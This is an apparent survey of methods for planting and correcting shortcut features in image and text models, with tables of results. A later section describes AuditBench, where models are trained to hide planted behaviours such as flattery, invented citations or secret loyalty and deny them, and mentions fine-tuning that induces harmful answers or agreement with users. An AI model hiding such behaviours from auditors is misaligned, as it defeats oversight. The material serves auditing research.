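Restricting the penalty to the "tench" output leaves the timestamp's effect on the other 999 outputs unpenalized, so a timestamp could still make the model classify a tench as a web site. An evaluator should therefore check which classes the model wrongly predicts on the poisoned test set, not only whether it has stopped wrongly predicting "tench".

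### Correcting only some images

Reactive correction, which Bareeva and colleagues call R-ClArC, applies P-ClArC only when an image meets a condition. The network first runs without correction. If the condition holds, the method removes the relevant artifacts from the activations and reruns the later layers. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, that a linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations, or both.

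When an image calls for several corrections, the program removes them together. With the artifacts' CAVs as the columns of a matrix V, and z the average activation of images with none of these artifacts, it replaces the activations a with

a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z).

The inverse prevents the correction from subtracting the shared part of overlapping CAVs twice. Correcting for each additional artifact removes another direction that valid features may need. On the ten-class bird dataset, removing the directions for all ten objects on every image cut a VGG-16's clean accuracy from 91.8% to 4.6%. Reactive correction with both conditions kept it at 91.8%.

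The table covers the green boxes and ISIC 2019, and each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy with the artifact. In the ISIC test, the researchers corrected for natural band-aids, skin markers and reflections, and made a poisoned test set by pasting reflections onto every image.

| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | If class predicted | If artifact detected | If both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
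| ResNet-18, box | 98.8% / 12.1% | 40.1% / 100% | 40.1% / 100% | 97.6% / 97.0% | 97.6% / 97.0% |
| VGG-16, box | 98.8% / 27.3% | 59.9% / 0% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 95.2% / 3.0% | 98.8% / 27.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0, box | 99.4% / 6.1% | 91.6% / 3.0% | 99.4% / 6.1% | 99.4% / 3.0% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| ResNet-18, reflection | 83.3% / 50.1% | 61.0% / 45.1% | 83.3% / 59.5% | 83.0% / 46.2% | 83.0% / 50.3% |
| VGG-16, reflection | 79.5% / 20.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 79.2% / 27.4% |
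| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 85.3% / 57.9% | 51.5% / 51.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% | 83.5% / 59.8% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

The box results are weaker than they look. The test set has 100 birds of each class, and the percentages fit a split of 33 birds with a box, all class 0, and 167 without one. P-ClArC's 40.1% on the ResNet-18 is then 67 out of 167, and 67 is exactly the number of class 0 birds without a box, so the corrected network evidently put every bird in class 0. That also explains the 100% on birds with a box. Correction triggered by the detector gets 97.0% in much the same way, by predicting class 0 whenever it finds a box. A poisoned test set with boxes on both classes would have revealed this.

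On the VGG-16, P-ClArC did the opposite and put every bird in class 1. Predicting class 1 also triggers the class-based correction, so that correction could not change any answer. On this network and the EfficientNet-B0, no reactive version that fully preserved clean accuracy raised accuracy on images with the box. Checking only clean accuracy would have missed that these corrections did not help.

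The ISIC results are better evidence. Correcting when the network predicted an associated class raised poisoned accuracy by 8 to 28 points across the three networks and lowered clean accuracy by 0 to 7 points. P-ClArC's clean result on the EfficientNet-B0 shows another collapse, with an accuracy of 51.5% and an F1 score, averaged over eight classes, of 8.5%. A network that gives the same answer for every image and is right 51.5% of the time has an F1 of 2 × 0.515 / 1.515 = 0.68 for that class and zero for the other seven, for an average of 8.5%. The answer was presumably "mole", as moles make up about half of the collection.

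If the detector misses an artifact, the correction does not run and the network keeps using the shortcut. Every image in the poisoned ISIC test has a reflection, so a perfect detector would have triggered the correction every time. Yet on the VGG-16, detector-triggered correction reached only 27.6%, compared with 56.8% for P-ClArC. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such differences to conditions that fail to trigger. Their detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out data with natural reflections, but for the test images the researchers cut out reflections using heatmaps and pasted them in, and the network may represent these differently. P-ClArC also removed the directions for band-aids and skin markers from every image, so missed reflections may not explain the whole difference.

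When the detector wrongly flags a clean image, it exposes that image to all of P-ClArC's side effects. This is probably why the detector-triggered version misclassified six more clean bird images than the uncorrected VGG-16.

Even a correct trigger doesn't make the correction more precise. Before correction, the EfficientNet-B0 trained on ten classes recognised 97.0% of the class 0 birds with planted objects. After class-triggered correction, it recognised none of them, although its accuracy on birds without the objects fell only from 86.6% to 83.4%.

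### Two shortcuts at once

The tests so far measure whether a correction damages valid features. A correction may also leave those features intact but cause the network to rely on a different shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to test for this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, urban cars usually appear with alleys and fire hydrants, and country cars with forest roads and cows.

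The background matches the car in 95% of training images, and so does the object, independently of the background. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%, which is about ten of the 4,000 training images in each class. The test set contains all eight combinations of car, background and object in equal numbers.

Li and colleagues report three accuracy gaps, for images with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both. Each gap is the accuracy on those images minus the accuracy on a mix like the training data, so zero is ideal. Worst group accuracy would be a poor measure here because it mostly reflects the images in which neither cue matches.

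| Training | Labels supplied | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Discarding images to equalise groups | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Discarding images to equalise groups | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
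| Last Layer Ensemble | None | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When Group DRO had only background labels, the background gap shrank to about a quarter of its original size, but the object gap more than doubled. With only object labels, the object gap shrank and the background gap grew. All four label-based methods that Li and colleagues tried showed this pattern when given labels for only one cue.

Methods that infer the shortcut from an early version of the network have the same problem. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to the images that an early network gets wrong. It widened the object gap when that network had trained for one pass and the background gap when it had trained for two.

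Li and colleagues report the same effect for natural shortcuts in ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker. For example, training on images with altered textures increased the share of carton images that a network recognised only with the help of a watermark. The increase was six percentage points, or three images, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of a shared network. One layer is trained on the original images, and each of the others on images with one cue automatically altered, for instance by swapping the background. Another small classifier estimates which alteration an image most resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. The method shrank all three gaps and lost only about one point of accuracy on the training mix. It doesn't need labels for each image, but somebody has to know which cues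 are misleading and how to alter them, so it doesn't protect against cues nobody has noticed.

### Lost support or greater reliance

A widening gap is easy to read as a sign that the network has started to use the other cue more. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that it can widen even if the network's use of that cue has not changed at all. In a simple linear model, each cue adds evidence of strength

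s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of training examples in which it points to the right label. Cues that point to the wrong label subtract the same amount, and the model is right if the total is positive.

Suppose that the background and the object each have ρ = 0.95, as in UrbanCars, and that the shape of the car points to the right label in 90% of cases. Their strengths are 2.94, 2.94 and 2.20, respectively. For a car with an unusual background and a usual object, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 + 2.94 = 2.20, so the model is right. If a correction removes the object's contribution, the total becomes −0.74 and the model is wrong, because the background has the same strength as before and the object no longer offsets it.

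When both cues mislead, removing the object raises the total from −3.68 to −0.74. So in this model, a correction never makes the worst group worse, though it can make the model wrong about other groups it previously got right. Not every shortcut has to be corrected, because the model gets all groups right once the valid evidence is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined.

Alavi tested whether removing one shortcut shifts reliance to another, using CIFAR-10 cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained ResNet-18 networks with every combination of these shortcuts randomised, which removes their connection to the label. On images where the newly randomised shortcut had matched the correct label and a remaining shortcut matched the wrong one, accuracy fell by 33 points on average.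 With all four randomised, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 71%.

In a version with eight shortcuts, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. The same experiment showed that tests that count changed predictions can miss shortcuts. Altering one of the eight rarely changed a prediction because the other seven still supported the original answer. In three of five runs, such a test found no shortcuts, while a test based on changes in the network's output scores found all eight. A small gap between clean and poisoned accuracy can therefore mean that other shortcuts are masking the effect of the planted one.

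The effect is smaller when the valid evidence is strong. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

In a rerun of UrbanCars, JTT again narrowed the background gap, from −8.3 to −1.2, and widened the object gap, from −10.1 to −16.4. EIIL, which also infers groups, left the object gap unchanged in the rerun but had more than doubled it in one of Li and colleagues' tests, so the size of the effect depends on how researchers train and tune each method. Randomising both cues brought all three gaps to within about two points of zero.

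That result used exact edits. If an editing program sometimes changes the bird along with the background but keeps the old label, the network learns to ignore the bird. Alavi found that worst group accuracy was 93.4% when only the background was randomised, but fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were faulty in this way. Correction methods that alter the training images can therefore damage valid features as badly as methods that edit activations, so someone needs to inspect a sample of the edits.

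### Checks to add to a planted test

Measuring clean accuracy separately for each class would reveal a network that predicts the same class for every input. Such a network scores 100% on that class and zero on the rest, which is easy to miss in an average.

An evaluator can choose the classes related to the artifact as in the ImageNet test, by inserting the artifact into validation images before correcting the model and ranking the classes by how much their outputs change. Large decreases matter as well as increases, because a network can use a feature as evidence against a class. Results for a single class are noisy with 50 test images per class, but the 20 most affected classes together provide 1,000 images.

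Testing whether a correction shifts reliance to another shortcut requires planting a second artifact and giving the correction method no information about it. The evaluator should insert it independently of the first within each class, so that the first artifact's CAV doesn't include it, and confirm that the uncorrected model relies on both. In a separate run, the evaluator can make the two overlap, as the timestamp and white box did. The test set needs four versions of every image: one with neither artifact, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

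Accuracy on these versions shows which images the correction has made worse. To find out why, the evaluator should also take images without the first artifact and measure how much adding the second changes the model's output scores, before and after correction. If this effect has grown, the model relies more on the second artifact. If it has stayed the same but accuracy has fallen on images with both artifacts, the first had been cancelling out the second.

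## Planting shortcuts in text and language models

Adding a word to a sentence changes what the sentence says, unlike adding a timestamp to the corner of a photograph, which leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Researchers who plant a shortcut in text therefore have to check that the label is still correct. They cannot simply use a program to paste in a topic or a political slant, so they plant these shortcuts by choosing which existing texts the model trains on.

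### Inserting words

In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts from one class, then fine-tuned language models on the texts with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is popular and takes little compute. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer.

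One date per text was enough to determine nearly all of a model's predictions. In one test, every training text of one class contained a date. When all 25,000 test texts also contained a date, the model put 24,686 of them in that class. A model trained without dates split the texts 14,003 to 10,997.

Higher ranks strengthened the effect when one token was inserted per text, but weakened it when inserted tokens made up 10% of the text. Mateos Salles concludes that higher ranks make models more robust to heavy insertion. This is doubtful because the effect is measured as the gap between accuracy on test texts that carry the artifact in the same class as in training and accuracy on clean texts. A model that is better at the task therefore has less room to gain from the artifact. On movie reviews, the smallest model's gap fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64, but it also fell to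 5.3 at rank 1 when training lasted 60 times as long. The higher rank and the longer training may each have simply produced a better classifier. Testing with the artifact on the opposite class would show whether the model relied on it less.

The thesis also tests correcting the data itself by having a language model paraphrase every training text, in the hope of removing out-of-place words. Paraphrasing removed most HTML tags and dates, but names often survived because the model found a meaning for them. When the program added "Aquamarine" to a review that read "simplistic, silly and tedious", the paraphrase became a complaint about a movie called *Aquamarine*, though the sentiment label was still correct. Grammar correctors did worse, keeping roughly 70% to 95% of the inserted tokens.

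When at least three quarters of the tokens survived paraphrasing, inserting the other class's token into test texts changed 62% to 85% of the predictions. When most of the tokens disappeared, the network misclassified 18% to 22% of test texts after insertion, almost regardless of how many tokens had survived. These errors may not reflect the shortcut at all, because the same network misclassifies about 20% of ordinary reviews.

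### Selecting texts

Selection leaves every text unedited. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) grouped training texts by their representations in a trained network and found the most common label in each group. They removed the training texts with other labels and tested only on texts whose labels differed from their group's most common one.

In one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Selection kept 82% of the training pairs. A large RoBERTa network trained on these got 31.3% of the test pairs right, compared with 73.5% after training on everything and 71.8% after training on a random sample of the same size. Random guessing would get about 50%, which suggests that the network was following the planted correlations and not merely struggling with hard examples. On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from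 another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 50.5%.

Correction methods hardly helped. Giving less weight to examples that a weak model finds easy raised accuracy on the question pairs to 33.1%, and training only on the most ambiguous third raised it to 32.5%. The gains on MultiNLI were below one point. These methods emphasize counterexamples, but the selection had removed the counterexamples it could identify. Restoring 20% of them closed about half of the gap.

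Selecting texts this way produces no named artifact, and it lacks the exact labels and matched pairs that an inserted date provides. A group may share a topic, a sentence pattern or something nobody would recognise, and some of the removed texts may be hard or mislabelled rather than counterexamples. The usual compromise is to select on one feature that people can name, such as a topic, although other features may correlate with it, as with the water jets in photographs.

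### Six datasets with a second, hidden shortcut

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (2023), Ravichander, Stacey and Rei tested what a text classifier learns when a correction method targets only one of two shortcuts. They built six datasets of paired inputs, each with two possible labels. Three use sequences of ten numbers, with questions such as whether the first sequence starts with the larger number. The other three use English sentences and test synonyms, the logic of "and" and "or", and pronouns that take common sense to resolve.

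Each dataset has a known shortcut based on a particular token and a hidden one based on an overlap between the two inputs. In the synonym task, both sentences follow the template "What the group hate most is the …", and the second follows from the first if their final words are synonyms. The known shortcut replaces "hate" with "like" to signal that the second sentence follows, or with "love" to signal that it does not. This changes the sentences' meaning but not whether the final words are synonyms, so the label stays correct. For the hidden shortcut, each sentence begins with "What we think" or "What we believe". Matching openings signal that the second sentence follows, and different openings signal that it does not. Each label has its own version of each cue, so a model cannot infer the label from a cue's absence.

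The researchers trained BERT, then a standard language model, with three correction methods. All three use p, the probability that a model relying only on the token gives to the correct label:

- Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p, up to a scaling factor, so examples that the token makes easy count for little.
- Product of experts multiplies the network's probabilities by those of the token-only model during training, so the network gains little by learning the token as well.
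- Confidence regularization trains on the uncorrected model's own predictions, made less confident as p rises.

The table shows how often predictions agreed with the hidden cue, where 50% means the cue had no influence. The last column is the uncorrected model's accuracy on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization | Accuracy without cues |
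|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 94.5% |
| Sums | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 83.0% |
| Divisibility | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% | 49.9% |
| Synonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% | 67.6% |
| Logic | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 100% |
| Pronouns | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% | 50.2% |

Reweighting and product of experts succeeded completely when judged by the token alone. They cut agreement with the token from 85–99% to about 50% on all six tasks. But agreement with the hidden cue rose on every task, reaching nearly 100% on the two that BERT could not do at all. Ravichander and colleagues write that correction consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue. Under confidence regularization, however, reliance rose on only three tasks and fell slightly on the other three.

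As in Alavi's image experiments, the rise does not necessarily mean that the network relies more on the remaining cue. Suppose that two thirds of the test examples contain a token that is unrelated to the overlap. A model that follows the token when it is present and the overlap otherwise will agree with the overlap in 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 100% = 67% of cases. If a correction makes the model ignore the token and changes nothing else, agreement rises to 100%, which is close to the result for divisibility. Either explanation is equally bad for someone using the corrected model.

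In a second experiment, the token was the only planted shortcut. Reweighting raised accuracy on the greater-number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, but BERT still performed at chance on divisibility and pronouns. Removing a shortcut can't help a model that can't learn the valid rule. Current language models resolve such pronouns easily, so the failure on pronouns reflects BERT's limits more than those of the correction method.

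### Finding and correcting shortcuts with edited texts

A hidden cue is harmless to the evaluator only if somebody finds it. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava, in *UNMASK*, automated the search for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that is true or false for any text, for example whether the second sentence contains "never".
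2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The program checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts that have the pattern but a different true label.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and another model checks the edits. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the label drops by enough.
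5. The same code sorts the training texts into groups, which replace human artifact labels in methods such as Deep Feature Reweighting.

The fourth step tests whether a model uses a correlation found in the data. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests on MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten.

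Ravuru and Srivastava tested correction on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which word overlap is misleading. A version of product of experts that also reweights the groups raised BERT's accuracy there from 52.4% to 65.0%. On a collection of online comments, where mentions of a religion or ethnic group can serve as a shortcut for toxicity, Deep Feature Reweighting raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published result of 70.1% using human group labels. Neither method was best on both tasks, so choosing a method still requires testing it on the data in question.

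UNMASK's edits are its weak point. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. If the other 6% change the meaning, the classifier's probability could correctly fall. An edit that turns a contradiction into agreement could move the probability by almost 100 percentage points, so six such edits in a hundred could shift the average by up to six points, twice the three-point threshold. UNMASK also removes several patterns together when they occur in the same text, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

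As a check, the researchers applied the method to movie reviews, where it found ten strongly predictive words or phrases in each of two datasets. None of the 13 they could test counted as a shortcut, which they consider correct because sentiment words are valid evidence. However, an edit that preserves the sentiment has to replace "terrible" with something like "awful", so the result shows only that the classifier does not depend on one particular word.

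UNMASK misses any topic or style that a simple line of code can't detect. The shortcuts it looked for also occurred naturally in the data, so there was no complete list of them to show how many it missed. Inserting dates or country names as shortcuts would provide such a list.

### Telling the model to use the shortcut during training

Language models that follow instructions allow a different kind of correction. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, October 2025) added an instruction to the training prompts that told the model to use the shortcut, then left the instruction out at test time. The idea is that when the instruction already leads the model to use the shortcut, training is less likely to make the shortcut a general habit.

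For their planted test, they used restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the subjects it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews had the opposite correlation, so relying on the mention of ambiance lowered accuracy. No training review contradicted the shortcut, so Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting could not have run.

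The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on these reviews at least ten times per condition. One of the instructions was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The training answers stayed the same. At test time, the prompt either had no added instruction or said that scores range from 0 to 4 regardless of category. The researchers averaged accuracy across the sentiment scores so that common scores did not dominate.

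Models trained with the instruction did much better on the reversed test than both the original Llama and a model fine-tuned on the same reviews without the instruction. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. Adding a warning only at test time made little difference, and training with even the worst of the six instructions worked substantially better. Inoculation also beat the alternatives in a variant where the shortcut was food instead of ambiance and the prompts had no list of subjects, which made the correlation harder to notice.

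Instructions that described the correlation worked better than ones that ordered the model to give ambiance reviews a higher score. Referring to ambiance as a listed category worked better than the vaguer "reviews about ambiance", but spelling out the exact scores worked slightly worse. Instructions about the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the gain did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

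Wichers and colleagues propose choosing an instruction before training by measuring how strongly it makes the original model use the shortcut. They subtracted accuracy on reviews that reverse the planted correlation from accuracy on reviews that fit it. Across the instructions they tried, including neutral and unrelated ones, this difference had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training. The method was less predictive on their other tasks. On a maths task where the model learned to agree with users, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if …" greatly reduced the instruction's benefit.

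They explain the pattern with a simple model. Let T* be the level of the unwanted behaviour in the training answers, and Tₛ the level that the instruction already produces in the untrained model. After training with the instruction, the behaviour under an ordinary prompt changes by

k(T* − Tₛ),

where k is the share of the training effect that carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose that the behaviour starts at 10, the training answers show it at 100, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises it to 100. If the instruction already produces a level of 80, training has only 20 points left to teach, and the behaviour ends at 30.

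The same formula predicts that if the instruction also brings out a trait the training should teach, the model will learn less of that trait too. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the training answers were both empathetic and playful, but the goal was to teach only empathy. Asking for playful answers during training suppressed both traits, presumably because playful answers also tend to be empathetic. This overlap between traits is the text version of an artifact that shares a direction with valid features.

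Inoculation also requires someone to know the shortcut well enough to describe it, and a base model that doesn't follow instructions is no help in choosing among candidate instructions. The fine-tuned Llama relied more on ambiance when a test prompt told it to, so the method makes the shortcut depend on the prompt without removing the model's ability to use it. A test with only ordinary prompts would miss this, so evaluators should also run the test set with the training instruction.

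### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on activations instead of prompts. Researchers find a direction that represents the unwanted concept and remove it by projecting it out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without that concept. P-ClArC uses a similar projection, but in CAFT the later layers can adapt to it.

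In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP. One test involves fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model with 32 billion parameters gave such answers 4.0% of the time, not counting incoherent ones. Two versions of CAFT reduced this to 0.5% and 2.4%, but success on the trained task, writing flawed code, also fell from 93.9% to 84.8% and 87.3%.

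GRASP finds the direction without labels. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and takes the strongest single pattern in each layer's weight change, an output direction u and an input direction v. It then discards that model and starts again, removing from every gradient g its part along this pattern:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ.

The model keeps what it already represented along these directions but can't learn to rely on them in new ways. On the flawed code, GRASP reduced harmful answers to zero and kept task success at 92.3%. The difference between 0.5% and zero is only four answers in 800, so GRASP's clearer advantage is in task success.

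GRASP assumes that the unwanted pattern dominates the weight change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that it finds the pattern when the pattern is consistent across examples and much stronger than the task's average effect, and the task itself is varied. If a simple task dominates instead, GRASP will block the task.

They also planted a political slant by choosing which posts to train on. From a collection of Reddit posts about personal finance, they took all 2,385 that GPT-4o had classified as right-leaning and added 1,022 neutral ones. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on these posts and asked it about unrelated political topics, such as immigration and gun control. The probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.336 to 0.473. A version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions lowered it to 0.459, and removing the directions only at test time lowered it to 0.416. GRASP lowered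 it to 0.397, undoing 55% of the increase.

The scores for financial content make this less impressive. On a scale from 0 to 5, the model scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so the original model was better on both measures. Fine-tuning a model on a politically balanced selection of the same posts would show how much of the drop came from the political slant and how much from Reddit's casual style.

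The slant also differs from the ambiance shortcut, which is a feature of the input that predicts the right answer. The slant is a property of the texts the model learns to produce, and it spreads to prompts that have nothing to do with finance. The evaluator therefore has no poisoned test set in the usual sense and has to choose unrelated questions and judge the answers.

### Planting a behaviour and testing whether auditors find it

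Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, plant whole behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behaviour when asked.

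An auditing agent, itself a language model, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this rate to 58.0% by having another model write many text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or alter the model's activations were less useful overall, and one meant to steer the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

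These results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. It gave only modest gains on models that had learned from demonstrations, and these gains mostly vanished with the stronger training. An evaluator who had planted behaviours only through documents would have greatly overrated the tool.

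As with a planted shortcut, the researchers know what they planted, can vary how they plant it, and can compare the result with the original model. Some behaviours also appear only in certain contexts, just as a shortcut takes effect only when the artifact is present. But the training teaches the behaviour directly, whereas a model picks up a planted shortcut as a by-product of learning the task. An auditor also has to describe the problem in words, with no label or mask to start from.

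*AuditBench* measures discovery, not removal, but it contains most of what a removal test would need. For each model, the researchers generated 50 situations designed to bring out the behaviour and measured how often it appeared, using the original Llama as a reference. Someone could repeat this measurement after retraining a model or applying GRASP. However, the behaviours come from LoRA additions to the original weights, so a fair test would have to rule out subtracting those additions, which would remove the behaviours exactly.

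## Judging what a planted test says about shortcuts that arise naturally

If a correction method fails to remove a planted shortcut, that refutes the claim that it removes shortcuts in general, provided that the uncorrected model relied on the artifact, the method had the labels or masks it needs, and the evaluator tuned it properly. A method that fails on a very strong artifact may still work on a weak one. A success supports only the narrower claim that the method works on artifacts of similar strength and form for users with similar labels.

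### The same methods on planted and natural artifacts

The most direct evidence comes from running the same methods on natural and planted artifacts, as Pahde and colleagues did in *Reveal to Revise*. On skin images, they compared band-aids with the planted text "Clever Hans". On hand X-rays, they compared the radiologists' lead "L" marker with the same text, which they wrote on half of the X-rays of the youngest children. To build test sets poisoned with the natural artifacts, they cut band-aids and "L"s out of some images and pasted them onto others.

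The planted text was usually far stronger than the natural artifacts. It lowered the uncorrected VGG-16's accuracy on skin images by about 68 points, while band-aids lowered it by about 9. The table gives the drop in points for each artifact and the share of it that each method recovered.

| Data and network | Artifact | Points lost | RRR | CDEP | P-ClArC | A-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
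| Skin, VGG-16 | Band-aid | 8.6 | 34% | 9% | 17% | 19% |
| | Text | 67.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | Band-aid | 6.5 | 5% | 11% | −14% | −9% |
| | Text | 53.9 | 74% | 44% | −2% | 18% |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 5.3 | 0% | – | 6% | 0% |
| | Text | 60.6 | 59% | – | −1% | 81% |
| Hand, VGG-16 | "L" | 16.4 | 21% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| | Text | 66.7 | 67% | 15% | 17% | 77% |
| Hand, ResNet-18 | "L" | 9.3 | 25% | 0% | 12% | 84% |
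| | Text | 14.3 | 22% | −6% | 11% | 19% |
| Hand, EfficientNet-B0 | "L" | 4.5 | 16% | – | 9% | −16% |
| | Text | 21.1 | 25% | – | 4% | 22% |

On the VGG-16 with skin images, the four methods rank in the same order for both artifacts. On the other two networks, the top method changes with the artifact: CDEP replaces RRR in first place on the ResNet-18, and P-ClArC moves from last to first on the EfficientNet-B0.

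I would be reading too much into these two reversals if they counted as a real difference between the artifacts.

P-ClArC leads by only 0.3 points on the EfficientNet-B0, or about eight of some 2,500 test images, and RRR ranks first by F1 score. Band-aids had so little effect on these networks that the test can hardly rank the methods.

On the hand X-rays, one difference between the planted and natural artifacts is too large to dismiss. With the ResNet-18, A-ClArC raised accuracy on images with a pasted "L", the natural artifact, from 66.6% to 74.4%, while RRR reached only 68.9%. With the planted text, RRR was slightly ahead. Choosing RRR based on the planted test would therefore have meant 5.5 points lower accuracy on the natural artifact. These two artifacts are the pair closest in strength, and the other three methods recovered similar shares of the lost accuracy on both. Matching the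 strength seems to help, but doesn't guarantee that a result carries over.

In two of the six pairs, the method that did best on the planted artifact also did best on the natural one. Choosing at random would pick the best method for the natural artifact in 1.7 pairs on average. Choosing by the planted test would have given results 1.3 points below the best choice for the natural artifact, compared with 1.6 points below for a random choice. Six comparisons on two datasets are a small sample, but they give little reason to pick a method by its rank on one planted artifact.

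Planted tests can also exaggerate how much a correction method harms a model. Removing the text with P-ClArC cut the VGG-16's clean accuracy on hand X-rays from 80.3% to 58.8%, while removing the "L" left that accuracy unchanged.

A more specific finding carried over better to natural artifacts. *Navigating Neural Space* used RR-ClArC on a VGG-16 with two ways of computing the CAV. For planted timestamps, the correction recovered 15% of the lost accuracy with a support vector machine's CAV and 76% with a correlation-based one. For rulers, a natural artifact in the same skin images, the shares were 18% and 64%. For band-aids they were about 38% and 50%, but these are imprecise because the accuracies are rounded to whole points and only eight points had been lost. The advantage of correlation-based CAVs has a mathematical explanation that doesn't depend on whether the artifact was planted,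 which is probably why it also held for natural artifacts.

The band-aid results on the other two networks could not confirm it, because band-aids had so little effect there.

### Planted artifacts may be too strong or too simple

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that benchmarks exaggerate the shortcuts found in real data. They measure a feature's *magnitude* by how far it shifts the distribution of labels:

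ρ(a) = KL(P(y), P(y | a)),

where P(y) is the distribution of labels in the whole dataset, P(y | a) is the distribution among examples with feature a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. *Prevalence* is the share of examples with any feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 1 in the usual benchmarks. It was only 0.08 for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large photograph collection, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending.

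The difference reverses the conclusion about some methods. Kuang and colleagues used handwritten digits whose colour was linked to the digit to test four methods that need no artifact labels. The table gives accuracy on examples that contradict the link, except in the last row, which gives overall accuracy because there is no link.

| Planted correlation | Ordinary training | Four correction methods |
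|---|---|---|
| Strong and widespread | 48.5% | 65.6% to 68.3% |
| Strong but rare | 85.2% | 58.0% to 80.0% |
| Weak and rare | 91.1% | 68.4% to 83.6% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% to 84.1% |

All four methods train a helper model that is supposed to learn the shortcut, then give more weight to the examples the helper gets wrong. The weight is often the helper's loss divided by the sum of the helper's and the main model's losses. If the helper's loss is 0.1 and the main model's is 0.9, the example gets a weight of 0.1. When the shortcut is rare, most examples don't contain it, so the helper learns the real task from them and its loss on them falls. The main model's training then gives little weight to the examples that teach the task best.

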